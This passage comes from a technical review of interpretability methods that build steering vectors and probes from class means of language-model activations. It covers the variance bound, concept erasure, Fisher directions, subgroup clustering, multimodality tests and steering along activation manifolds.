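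If every activation in the category equaled the category mean, q would be the same in every context. The model could not then prefer "he" after a sentence about a king and "she" after one about a queen. To make that choice, it needs activations that differ. Let D be their variance around the category mean, q̄ the average of q, and I the information that the context gives about which of the two tokens comes next. Then

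D ≥ 16·q̄(1 − q̄)·I / |u|²

The proof has three steps:

1. The information I is at most Var(q) / (q̄(1 − q̄)), by a standard inequality.
2. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds ¼, so Var(q) is at most a sixteenth of the variance of u·h.
3. The variance of u·h is at most |u|² times D.

If "he" and "she" are equally common and the context nearly always determines which one appears, I is close to log 2 (about 0.69), and D must be at least about 2.8/|u|². For larger categories, the result is still a conjecture.

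Abrahao checked 286 pairs of tokens in four models, and the variance of u·h was above its minimum in all of them. The inequality is a theorem about exactly these quantities, so this result mostly confirms that the code works. The size of the gap is more informative. The median pair had 21 times the variance that the theorem requires, so the theorem explains why the spread isn't zero but not why it is so large.

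A better test is whether categories in which context matters more also have more spread. In all 16 combinations of model and category scheme, one component of the spread, the distance between token means, was larger in categories where the choice of token depended more on context. The information measured in one model also predicted the spread of token means in another, in all twelve ordered pairs of models, so the relation doesn't come only from measuring both quantities in the same model. The much larger variance among activations with the same next token showed no such relation.

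Abrahao proposes that this larger part stores context for the rest of the model's predictions, beyond the choice within one category. That is plausible, but the tests don't measure it. The component that passed the test is also made of differences between means, one level below the categories, so a defender of averages could accept the whole result and average by token instead of by category.

Training history gives some indirect support to Abrahao's reading. In versions of the Pythia models saved during training, the context share fell to about 67% early on, then rose past 83% while the models' predictions kept improving. If this spread were noise that training had yet to remove, it should have kept shrinking.

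### What remains when the means are equal

If the spread around the mean carries information about a class, some of that information should remain when the class means are equal. Suppose that 90% of class A members score −1 and 10% score +9, while 90% of class B members score +1 and 10% score −9. Both classes average 0, but a rule that assigns negative scores to A and positive scores to B is right 90% of the time. A random member of B also outscores a random member of A 81% of the time.

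This doesn't contradict the equal-means theorem, which covers cross-entropy but not accuracy. Cross-entropy heavily penalises the rare large misses. If a classifier uses these scores as its log-odds, its loss is 0.31 on nine examples out of ten and 9.0 on the tenth, for an average of 1.18. Guessing 50–50 every time gives a loss of only 0.69. Shrinking the scores reduces the loss, but the loss reaches 0.69 only when every score is zero. Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, so it would produce the constant guess and miss a rule that is 90% accurate.

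In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a practical case in medical imaging. Hospitals sometimes share an image model's activations on X-rays instead of the X-rays themselves. They wanted recipients to be able to detect a collapsed lung without learning whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. They applied LEACE, the erasing method from the previous section, to activations from 19,237 chest X-rays to make the mean activation the same for patients with and without a tube.

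After erasure, a linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser, scored exactly 0.5, which is chance. The theorem guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence about other kinds of leak. The team next trained classifiers that were also given the diagnosis, and tested whether they could pick out patients with tubes from others with the same diagnosis. The score was 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure.

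Part of this leak is unavoidable. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, against 11% of patients without one. Even if the tube made no difference to the average activation among patients with the same diagnosis, the overall means for tube and no tube would still differ by 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77 times the difference between the two diagnoses' means. To make the overall means equal while the diagnoses still differ, the eraser has to leave a difference in the opposite direction between tube and no tube within at least one diagnosis.

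But this linear remainder seems small. When the team fitted the eraser on the same activations it released, making the overall means exactly equal, logistic regression scored only 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses. Nonlinear classifiers recovered much more. The team also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using activations from four image models. After erasure, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, but small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. Nearly all of the information about the attribute survived removing the mean difference.

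Erasure also lowered the score of a linear detector for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. When the team instead equalised the means separately within each diagnosis, the detector still scored 0.865 and the leak was about the same, at 0.767. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the medical result rests on few such cases. The face photographs don't have this weakness and show the same pattern.

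### Covariance and the Fisher direction

The spread can also help when the class means differ. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means, and correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix Σ lists the covariances of all pairs of coordinates, so it describes how far a class spreads in each direction.

Suppose two classes of equal size have normal distributions whose means differ by δ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Projecting onto the line through the means keeps only the first coordinate. The projected means are 1 standard deviation apart, so the best threshold lies half a standard deviation from each and gives 69% accuracy.

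The second coordinate looks useless, because its mean is the same in both classes. But it rises and falls with the noise in the first. If an activation has a high second coordinate, its first coordinate is probably high by chance too, and a good classifier should discount it. The corrected weights from the previous section, Σ⁻¹δ, do this, and their direction is known as the Fisher direction. Here it is proportional to (1, −0.9), so the score is

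s = x₁ − 0.9·x₂

The means of s are still 1 apart, but its variance is 1 − 1.62 + 0.81 = 0.19, so its standard deviation is 0.44. The threshold is now 1.15 standard deviations from each mean, and accuracy rises to 87%. The extra 18 percentage points come entirely from the within-class spread.

This improvement requires a good estimate of Σ. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, compared with 4,096 for a class mean. With only a few hundred examples, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, as Sadeghi and Becker did in the experiments described earlier, makes it invertible.

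### Filters and patterns

In this example, the Fisher direction gives a weight of −0.9 to a coordinate that is unrelated to the class. Anyone who used the weights to identify which coordinates are related to the class would be wrong about half of them.

Brain imaging researchers had already met this problem. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, separate two goals that call for different methods. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates, while someone using recorded brain signals to communicate with a patient only needs to extract the right signal. The weights that best extract a signal from the recordings form a filter, and the way the recordings change with the signal is a pattern.

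*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of brain connectivity, gives a simple example. One connection equals the behaviour of interest minus some noise, and a second connection equals the noise. Their sum is exactly the behaviour, so the perfect predictor gives both the same weight, even though only the first is related to the behaviour. The covariance of each connection with the prediction shows this difference, because it is close to zero for the second.

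The same correction works for the two classes above. Multiplying the filter (1, −0.9) by Σ gives (0.19, 0), which points along δ. So δ is the pattern, and also the better direction to move along. Adding δ to the mean of class B gives exactly the mean of class A. Moving from the mean of B along the Fisher direction until the first coordinate has risen by the same amount also lowers the second coordinate by 0.9. Among members of A with an average first coordinate, the second has a standard deviation of only 0.44, so the new point is about two standard deviations below their average.

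Filters and patterns can point in very different directions in real language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The pattern and the difference of means had a cosine of 0.99, which is expected because algebra makes them nearly identical when there are two classes. The weights were also less stable than the difference of means. When each probe was trained on five different portions of the data, its two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of about 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the differences of means.

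*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tests the choice on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background, land or water, usually matches the type of bird. Results improved steadily as the study moved in small steps from the filter to the pattern. However, its argument for the pattern assumes that other features vary independently of the concept in the examples used to find the direction, so that they cancel out of the difference of means.

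### Confounds in a difference of means

Differences unrelated to the concept often don't cancel in the average. Suppose that a topic adds a vector g to an activation, and that 90% of the examples in class A are on this topic but only 20% of those in class B. The difference of means then contains 0.7·g as well as the concept. Collecting more examples of the same kind reduces random variation but leaves 0.7·g unchanged. Length, formatting and writing style can have the same effect. In the chest tube example, much of the mean difference between patients with and without a tube came from their different diagnoses. Matched pairs remove only the confounds that researchers thought to match.

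Xenos and colleagues use the spread to find and remove confounds that nobody has labelled. They compute a scatter matrix S for each class, which is like a covariance matrix but measures deviations from the mean of all the class means, not from the class's own mean. Then they form

M = S(target) − r·S(others)

where S(others) is the average over the other classes and r is a weight. The leading eigenvectors of M are directions in which the target class varies a lot, or lies far from the centre, while the other classes do neither. The team projects the target's centred mean onto the space that these directions span, and steers with what is left. The result is still a single vector made from class means, but the spread determines which parts of it to keep.

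In the planted-topic experiment described earlier, the projected vector lost 12% of its steering score, while the ordinary centred vector lost 46%. The projected vector was also almost perpendicular to the topic direction (cosine 0.071). The main comparison covered three models and four kinds of task: general concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthfulness. The new method beat six other steering methods in all twelve combinations of model and task. On general concepts, it scored 75% to 151% higher than the standard difference of means. A language model did most of the judging, but 23 human raters ranked the methods in the same order.

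The team tuned r and the number of directions separately for each concept to get these results. With both at default values, the method kept its advantage on general concepts, but on personality traits in Google's Gemma 2 it scored 76.5, slightly below the 77.2 of the plain difference of means. Prompting still did better than the tuned method on general concepts, scoring 0.97 against 0.78 on Llama 3.1 8B. The method also can't remove a confound that appears only in the target class, because the target class varies along both the confound and the concept, while the other classes vary along neither.

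This seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker, who found no direction that clearly steered truthfulness better than δ. One explanation is that correcting for covariance helps mainly when the examples contain confounds, which would also fit their finding that matching texts reduced the gain on sentiment. The corrections also differed, since Sadeghi and Becker gave less weight to directions with a large spread within the classes, while Xenos and colleagues deleted directions that the other classes share.

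A physics model's output can provide an exact measure of how far a concept has moved, unlike a language model's. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato et al., 2026) studies a small network that generates particle collisions after training on real data from the Large Hadron Collider. Many of these collisions produce a pair of muons, and the combined masses of pairs that come from a Z boson form a sharp peak near 91 GeV. The team wanted a vector that would shift this peak without changing the other pairs. Steering vectors made from differences of means and linear probes changed the generated masses, but not in a way that the team could interpret physically.

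They then used gradients, which measure how much each pair's mass would respond to a small change in the activations. They averaged the squared responses, because positive and negative responses could otherwise cancel out, and looked for a vector for which this average was large for pairs near the Z peak and small for all the others. Adding this vector moved the peak to chosen masses between about 80 and 105 GeV, close to the values predicted from the gradients, and barely changed most of the remaining spectrum. A random vector of the same length left the peak where it was.

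The peak also broadened as it moved, which the team attributes to pairs responding differently to the same vector. The experiment only partly supports using spread, because the successful method used gradients instead of activations and squares instead of means, and either change may account for the improvement.

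## The case that one average mixes several groups

Some researchers think that many classes contain several clouds of activations, rather than the single cloud around one centre that the objection from spread assumes. Activations for harmful prompts, for example, might form one cloud for weapons and another for fraud.

### The mixture formula

Suppose class A has several subgroups, with shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1, and means m₁, m₂ and so on. The class mean is the share-weighted average of the subgroup means:

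μ(A) = p₁·m₁ + p₂·m₂ + …

Because the shares add up to 1, μ(B) equals p₁·μ(B) + p₂·μ(B) + …, and subtracting this from μ(A) gives

δ = p₁·(m₁ − μ(B)) + p₂·(m₂ − μ(B)) + …

The overall difference of means is therefore the sum of the subgroup differences, each weighted by its subgroup's share. Guérand and Nguyen (2026) use this formula in *Topological Steering* to argue that if only some groups of harmful prompts carry the signal for refusal, the other groups dilute it.

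Mixing subgroups doesn't distort the average difference if every subgroup has the same difference vector, because the average is then that vector too. When the vectors differ, the parts they don't share cancel, as the sideways parts did in the earlier two-cluster example.

Suppose there are five subgroups of equal size, and their differences are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The squared length of the average is 5 × (1/5)² = 1/5, so its length is about 0.45. Its dot product with each of the five vectors is 1/5, and dividing by the length gives a cosine of about 0.45 as well. If every pair of vectors instead has cosine c, the length and the cosine both become √((1 + 4c)/5).

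A steering vector with a cosine of 0.45 can still work, but it has side effects. Adding the average moves an activation only 0.2 units in each of the five directions. To give a member of one group its full shift of 1 unit, the researcher has to multiply the average by 5, which also adds 1 unit in each of the other four directions. Because the directions are perpendicular, those four shifts combine into an unwanted movement of 2 units, twice the intended shift.

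When the groups have unequal shares of the class, the average matches the larger groups' differences more closely and the smaller groups' less closely. If one group makes up 60% of the class and the other four make up 10% each, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the large group's difference and only 0.16 with each of the others.

### Steering with medoids instead of a mean

In *MAST*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain from splitting up an average. They steered LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on four tasks: spatial relations, counting, distance and depth.

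For each task, they took 128 example questions and fed the model a correct and an incorrect answer to each. They averaged the activations at layer 16 over the tokens of each answer and subtracted one average from the other. They then divided each task's questions into five clusters, based on the activation at the last token before the answer, rather than averaging all the differences into one vector. Their clustering algorithm, K-medoids, represents each cluster by its medoid, the member with the smallest total squared distance to the others. For a new question, the method finds the three most similar of the 20 medoids. It then steers the model with a weighted sum of those medoids' differences, each smoothed somewhat with the rest of its cluster.

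The clusters' steering directions were not well aligned with the average direction for their task. The mean cosine was 0.65 for counting, 0.58 for spatial relations, 0.42 for distance and 0.36 for depth. The last two are close to the 0.45 that five perpendicular directions would have with their average.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four tasks, for LLaVA and for a second model, Qwen2-VL-7B.

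| Method | LLaVA-v1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.9 | 77.4 |
| Random direction | 52.3 | 77.1 |
| Mean vector | 49.7 | 77.4 |
| Rival method that also routes by cluster | 51.1 | 77.5 |
| Routing to medoids | 68.0 | 80.8 |

On LLaVA, the mean vector did worse than a random one, while routing to medoids raised accuracy by 17 points. The gain was only 3.4 points on Qwen2-VL, and about 1 point or less on a separate test of whether LLaVA reports objects that are not in the image.

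The rival method also chooses a vector by cluster, but it barely helped either model, so something in the medoid method besides clustering must matter. The comparison somewhat favoured the medoid method, because Chen and colleagues chose the layer by scanning for the one where their own method worked well, although they did tune the strength of most of the other methods.

The missing baseline is a separate mean vector for each task. The mean vector in the table averages over all four tasks, so its failure shows, unsurprisingly, that counting and depth need different vectors, but not that counting itself contains five groups.

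The differences come from complete answers, but the method applies them before the model has answered. To test whether this matters, the team computed differences between two instructions instead, one to use the image and one to ignore it. With these differences, the medoid method lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 47.3% to 22.0%, though the team notes that other instructions might work better.

The benefit may therefore depend on the correct answers to the examples used. A vector from an example whose correct answer was "left" might simply push the model toward "left". Averaging over many examples would cancel this effect, but the differences of a few medoids might not cancel it. If similar questions tend to have the same answer, routing would then raise accuracy by copying answers from similar examples, without improving the model's use of the image. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation,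 but it fits the failure of both the mean and the control.

### Matching clusters of truthful and untruthful activations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, tried a similar idea on six language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They worked with attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Each head has its own small activation vector.

At each head, they ran K-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters and represents each by its mean. They clustered truthful and untruthful examples separately, using the same number of clusters for both, between two and six. They then paired each untruthful cluster with a truthful one, choosing the pairing whose vectors pointed in the most similar directions. One version of the method steers each input with the vector that best lines up with its current activation, and another uses the vector of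 the nearest cluster.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Answers score well if they are both true and informative. On average across the six models, the alignment version raised the score by 34.2% and the nearest-cluster version by 28.5%. The plain difference of means, applied to heads chosen in the same way, raised it by 16.2%, and the strongest competitor, which applies one fixed transformation to every input, by 17.4%. One of the two cluster versions had the best score on four of the six models.

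Much of that average comes from the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from 0.279 to 0.572. Without it, the alignment version gains about 20%, the fixed transformation about 21% and the plain difference of means about 6%. Clustering still beats the plain difference of means, but the alignment version no longer beats the fixed transformation, which treats all inputs alike.

On three further tasks with Llama 3 8B, the better of the two versions beat the plain difference by smaller margins. For example, it turned left-leaning political statements into right-leaning ones 50.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the best mean vector.

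Wang and colleagues suggest that truthfulness has several modes, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single vector pushes the model into whichever mode it produces most easily. In chat models, this is often a refusal like "I have no comment", which the benchmark counts as true but uninformative. Their figures for Llama 2 7B only partly support this. The alignment version cut refusals from 36.5% of answers to 8.1%, but the plain difference also cut them slightly, to 30.6%, although uninformative answers overall became more common.

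The pairing step also gives some reason to doubt the argument. It favours vectors that point the same way, and removing it lowered the nearest-cluster version's score on all six models, by 0.033 on average. If the groups needed very different directions, favouring similar ones should not help.

### Dividing activation space into regions

Both of these methods start from a labelled class and divide it. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divided up a model's whole activation space without labels. They used a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s in which every activation belongs to one of K regions. An activation in region k has the form

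x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's mean, and z is a list of ten numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The matrix Wₖ turns these ten numbers into movements within the region, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate. If region k has share πₖ and the noise has covariance Ψ, the probability density of an activation is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ · N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

where N is the normal density with the given mean and covariance. Training adjusts all the parameters to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The result combines two objections to a single average, because it has many means and also describes the spread around each one.

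The team trained such mixtures on 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", where movement within the region separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, such as one for film genres.

Broader concepts often covered several neighbouring regions, as emotion did with separate regions for happiness and surprise. A language model judged whether each of 670 regions shared a theme with each of its three nearest neighbours. It found at least one match for 61% of the regions and three matches for 20%. A class mean for "emotion" would therefore average over several regions, as the objection predicts.

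Whether a region's mean is enough depends on the task. When the team looked for the parts of Gemma's activations that determine a city's continent, country or language, region means alone did about as well as means plus spread. When the task was to track which option is correct in a multiple-choice question, using only the means reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%.

Moving activations toward a region's mean also steered the models better than adding a difference of means in most settings. But the two methods weren't directly comparable, because one moved activations toward a fixed point and the other added a vector, and they had different targets. Steering with a region's mean was meant to express a description of that region, while steering with a difference of means was meant to express a description of a sparse autoencoder feature. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 did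 not consistently improve steering.

### The same argument with a smaller result

Guérand and Nguyen look for groups with a tool from topology. They reduce the activations to 32 dimensions and connect any two points within a certain distance. As they increase this distance, small connected groups appear and then merge into larger ones. A group that stays separate over a wide range of distances is more likely to be real than one that merges right away.

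The method keeps long-lived groups of harmful prompts that have no counterpart among the harmless prompts. For each group, it subtracts the mean of the nearest harmless activations from the group's mean. It then takes a weighted sum of these differences to get a single steering vector.

The paper says the method is "not intended to outperform" highly optimised methods. It mainly measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are along the vector, in standard deviations of all the data. On five of six models, even at the layer where the new vector helped most, it improved this measure by only 0.001 to 0.018 over the difference of means.

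This is weak evidence against the argument, because the measure leaves almost no room for improvement. By the variance identity from the first section, it cannot exceed 2 for two classes of equal size, and the difference of means already scored 1.95 to 1.98 on these models. Harmful and harmless prompts are so easy to tell apart that subgroups hardly matter for classifying them.

The sixth model, Gemma 2 9B, was very different. Its score rose from 0.499 to 1.249, which suggests that the difference of means was a poor direction at that layer. The paper does not establish why. The new vector also steered Llama 3.1 8B. One automated judge rated 69% of the steered model's answers to harmful prompts as unsafe, up from 51% without steering. But that test did not include the difference of means, so it doesn't show that finding groups improved the steering.

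### Do clusters show separate groups?

K-means and K-medoids return as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even if the data have no gaps, so these clusters may not be distinct groups.

Suppose the data are numbers from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. K-means with two clusters splits them at 0 and returns cluster means of about −0.8 and 0.8. The average squared distance to the nearest cluster mean is 0.36, compared with 1 to the overall mean. Two clusters thus seem to describe the data much better, although there is only one group.

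The same cut can improve steering. Suppose the ideal shift for an input at x is d + x, so it changes smoothly across the distribution. Applying the average shift, d, to every input leaves an error of x on each, and a mean squared error of 1. Using a separate average for each half lowers the mean squared error to 0.36. More clusters would lower it further, until each had too few examples to give a reliable average. So better steering with clusters may show only that the vector should depend on the input.

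The results for medoids look more like this smooth case than like five real groups. If there were five groups, the benefit should peak at about five clusters, but average accuracy on the validation questions was 67.7% with five clusters per task, 72.5% with 16 and 72.9% with 64. With 64 clusters and 128 examples, each cluster has only two members on average, so the method is close to looking up the nearest example. Distance questions are the exception, since their accuracy was highest with five clusters, at 43%, and fell to 21% with 64.

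Chen and colleagues give several other reasons to believe in separate groups, but these are weaker than they appear:

- Within each task, every question's nearest medoid belonged to the right task. This is true by construction, because the comparison included only that task's medoids. With all 20 medoids, the figure was 76.7%, well above the 25% expected by chance. That shows that the tasks differ, but not that each task has subgroups.
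- The steering directions of different medoids were almost perpendicular for distance and depth, with average cosines of 0.03 and 0.06. But each of these directions comes from a single example. Two examples from the same cluster might be just as far from parallel, and the team does not report that comparison.
- Within every cluster, 17 directions or fewer captured 90% of the variance, out of a possible 4,096. However, an average cluster has about 26 members, and 26 points cannot vary in more than 25 directions around their mean.

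The team also shows UMAP maps of the activations in which the mean lies in an empty space between clusters. UMAP compresses many dimensions into two and is designed to keep neighbours together, but it does not preserve the distances between clusters, so a gap on the map may not exist in the original space. Even if the region around the mean is empty in the original space, that isn't evidence of several groups. In a single normal distribution with 4,096 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, nearly all points lie about 64 units from the mean, so the region around it is empty.

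The visual evidence for clusters of truthful activations has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues used four kinds of two-dimensional plot, which is better than relying on one. But for the additional plots, they chose the three heads per model where clustering improved most over the plain difference, so the plots don't show how common the pattern is.

They also tried choosing the number of clusters at each head by silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the next nearest one. This did worse on all six models than otherwise similar steering with a fixed number, though it should have worked well if the clusters were real groups. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since they chose the fixed number by how well it steered. But that number also varied from two to six between models, with no obvious pattern.

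Shafran and colleagues found thousands of regions, but these have the same ambiguity. Many small normal distributions can cover a smooth, curved surface, as tiles cover a dome, so the number of regions doesn't show how many separate pieces the surface has. They suggest that adding regions may mostly split broad concepts into smaller parts.

### Tests for multimodality

One way to test whether a class's activations come from a single group is to compare held-out likelihoods. A researcher fits a single normal distribution to half of the activations, fits a mixture of several normal distributions to the same half, and checks which makes the other half more probable. The test uses held-out data because a model with more components nearly always fits its own training data better.

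Shafran and colleagues measured how well mixtures with different numbers of regions reconstruct Gemma's activations at layer 18. On text not used to fit the mixtures, the error fell from 5.43 with 1,000 regions to 4.68 with 8,000 and 4.48 with 32,000. But this comparison starts at 1,000 regions, so it can't show whether several groups describe a particular class better than one.

If a mixture of several normal distributions fit a class's activations clearly better than a single one, that would rule out a single normal distribution, but it would not prove that the class has separate groups. A mixture would also fit better if the activations formed one continuous cloud that was curved or lopsided.

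The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan published in 1985, addresses this problem by looking for separate peaks. A distribution is unimodal if its density rises to one peak and then falls. Let F(x) be the share of the data at or below x. In the notation of *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014), the dip is

Dip(F) = inf over G in U of supₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

where U is the set of all unimodal distributions. In words, the test finds the unimodal distribution that stays closest to the data and measures the largest gap that remains. For class A in the earlier two-cluster example, the left-to-right coordinate has a dip of 0.25, the largest value possible.

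The test compares the dip with dips in samples of the same size from a uniform distribution to judge whether it is too large to be chance. *Z-Dip* (2025) explains that this is the least favourable unimodal case, so the test is conservative in detecting more than one peak. The researcher doesn't have to choose a number of clusters or a degree of smoothing.

However, the dip test works on one dimension, and activations have thousands. Testing every coordinate would produce many false alarms, so *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* uses a much stricter threshold, dividing the usual error rate by the number of dimensions times the number of examples. The groups may also differ only along a direction that combines many coordinates. *The UU-test for Statistical Modeling of Unimodal Data* (2020) describes the common workaround of running the test on each point's distances to all the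 others.

*Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) offers another solution that seems well suited to activations. It splits the data in two, searches one half for a promising direction, and runs the dip test along that direction on the other half. Using the same data for both steps would be misleading, because with thousands of dimensions, some direction will nearly always appear to have a gap.

Different tests of whether data form one group can still give different results. *A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances* (2023) compares three of them on images of handwritten digits. Their results differed on whether the 5s, the 6s and the 9s each form one group.

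The dip test can also miss real groups that overlap. Two normal distributions of equal size and spread have two peaks only if their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) includes simulated data from a process with two states whose means were about 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the dip test never detected more than one peak. A class can therefore be a mixture even if it has only one peak, and the mixture formula still applies.

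*Curveball Steering* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It uses a nonlinear method to compute a separate shift for each input, then measures the cosine between each shift and the difference of means. For corrigibility, a smoothed plot of these cosines has several peaks. But the number of peaks can depend on the amount of smoothing, and the nonlinear method may have introduced some of the structure. A dip test on the cosines would remove the first concern.

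Separate peaks would not prove that each group needs its own steering vector, because groups can be far apart and have the same difference from the other class. Disagreement among the differences would not prove that there are groups, either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less well when individual differences point in scattered directions, but differences can scatter as much within one broad group as across five tight ones. To test whether groups matter, researchers could compare using one vector per group with using a vector that changes smoothly with the input. If the smoothly changing vector steers new examples equally well, groups are not needed to explain the improvement over a single vector.

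## The case that the average is a state the model never enters

If the best steering vector changes smoothly from input to input, the activations may lie along a curve instead of in separate clumps. In the standard example, a language model answers questions like "What day is two days after Monday?", and its activations form a loop with the seven days in calendar order. Researchers call such a curve or surface an activation manifold. The average of several points on the manifold usually lies off it.

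### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as points equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the centre of the circle, which is a distance of 1 from every day and doesn't represent any of them.

Straight lines between days also leave the circle. The midpoint between two days that are k steps apart lies cos(πk/7) from the centre, which is 0.90 for neighbours, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is closest to Tuesday and Wednesday, as one would hope, but it is 0.81 from each of them, almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87).

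Averaging fails more badly when a class covers more of the circle. If a class evenly covers one-seventh of the circle, its mean lies at 97% of the radius, so the error is small. For half the circle the figure is 64%, and for the whole circle it is zero.

If the week is split into workdays and weekend, the mean of Monday to Friday lies 0.36 from the centre, toward Wednesday, and the mean of Saturday and Sunday lies 0.90 from the centre on the opposite side. These two means classify every day correctly, since each day is nearer to its own class's mean, though Monday and Friday only just. But the workday mean describes workdays poorly, because every real workday lies 1 from the centre. The difference of means is also a questionable direction to move along, because adding it to Saturday gives a point 0.56 from the centre and 0.44 from the nearest day, Thursday.

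### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects what a model does. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple sums with days, months, letters and ages, and recorded the activation at layer 28, just before the answer.

The weekday set had 49 questions, one for each combination of starting day and step from one to seven. The team first reduced the activations to the 64 directions in which they varied most. They then averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer, so the class mean for Wednesday covers seven questions. They drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the class means, closing it into a loop for days and months.

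They built a second curve from the model's behaviour, meaning the probability it gives each possible answer and the combined probability of everything else. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q, with the Hellinger distance, |√p − √q|/√2. If the shape of the activations matters, distances along the first curve should match distances along the second better than straight-line distances do.

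| Task | Correlation with behaviour, along the curve | Correlation with behaviour, straight line | Unnaturalness, curved path | Unnaturalness, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Both curves pass through the class means in the same order, so the distance along either one grows with the number of steps between two answers. If neighbouring class means were about equally far apart, the correlation would be nearly perfect even if the means zigzagged at random. The straight-line figures are more informative. On a flat circle, straight-line distance would correlate at about 0.98 with distance along the circle, so 0.89 and 0.53 suggest that the real loops bend in other dimensions too.

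The interventions are better evidence. For each pair of answers, the team moved the activation from one class mean to the other in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the model's output over 16 questions. Along the curve, the probability passed from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days, which the team calls "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single answer.

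The last two columns of the table measure this. At each step, the team computed how far the model's output was from the nearest point on the behaviour curve, then combined these distances over the path. The combined distance was 2.6 to 3.0 times as large for straight paths as for curved ones.

Another difference is that the straight-line method replaced the whole activation, while the curved method replaced only its components in the 64 chosen directions. This should hardly matter for weekdays, because 49 activations can differ from one another in at most 48 directions, but it could matter for ages, which had 909 questions.

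The team also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did. The fit (R²) was 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight line, and 0.78 for letters, compared with 0.23. It was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. Because the search didn't start from the activation curve, these results are good evidence that the bend matters to the model's output.

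The most visible example came from a small video model trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. When the team moved the model's activation along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. When they moved it along the straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its final position.

### Class means as points on the curve

Class means are still useful here, because the method draws its curves through them. Averaging the activations for the seven questions whose answer is Wednesday removes differences in wording and arithmetic, and leaves a point that the team treats as lying on the manifold. The method needs these narrow averages, since a broader average over all the days loses their order.

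Straight and curved paths also begin and end at the same class means. Adding the full difference between the Monday and Thursday means to Monday's gives Thursday's, whatever the shape of the path between them. The objection applies to partial steps, steps that overshoot, and inputs that start some way from the class mean.

Like the straight line, the curve between class means is an interpolation, since no question has an answer between Tuesday and Wednesday. Judging by the outputs, the curve is the better interpolation, but that doesn't show that ordinary inputs ever put the model in those states between the means. This is less of a concern for ages, which have 91 class means along the curve.

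It is also unclear how far the result extends. Days and ages have a known order, and the model's answer shows where it is on the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they have not tested concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, for which nobody knows the right shape in advance. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learned the geometry from the activations, so they did not need labelled class means or a prescribed loop or line. Their method reliably reached the target answer on all four tasks of an arithmetic benchmark, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers.

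### Curved steering for behaviours

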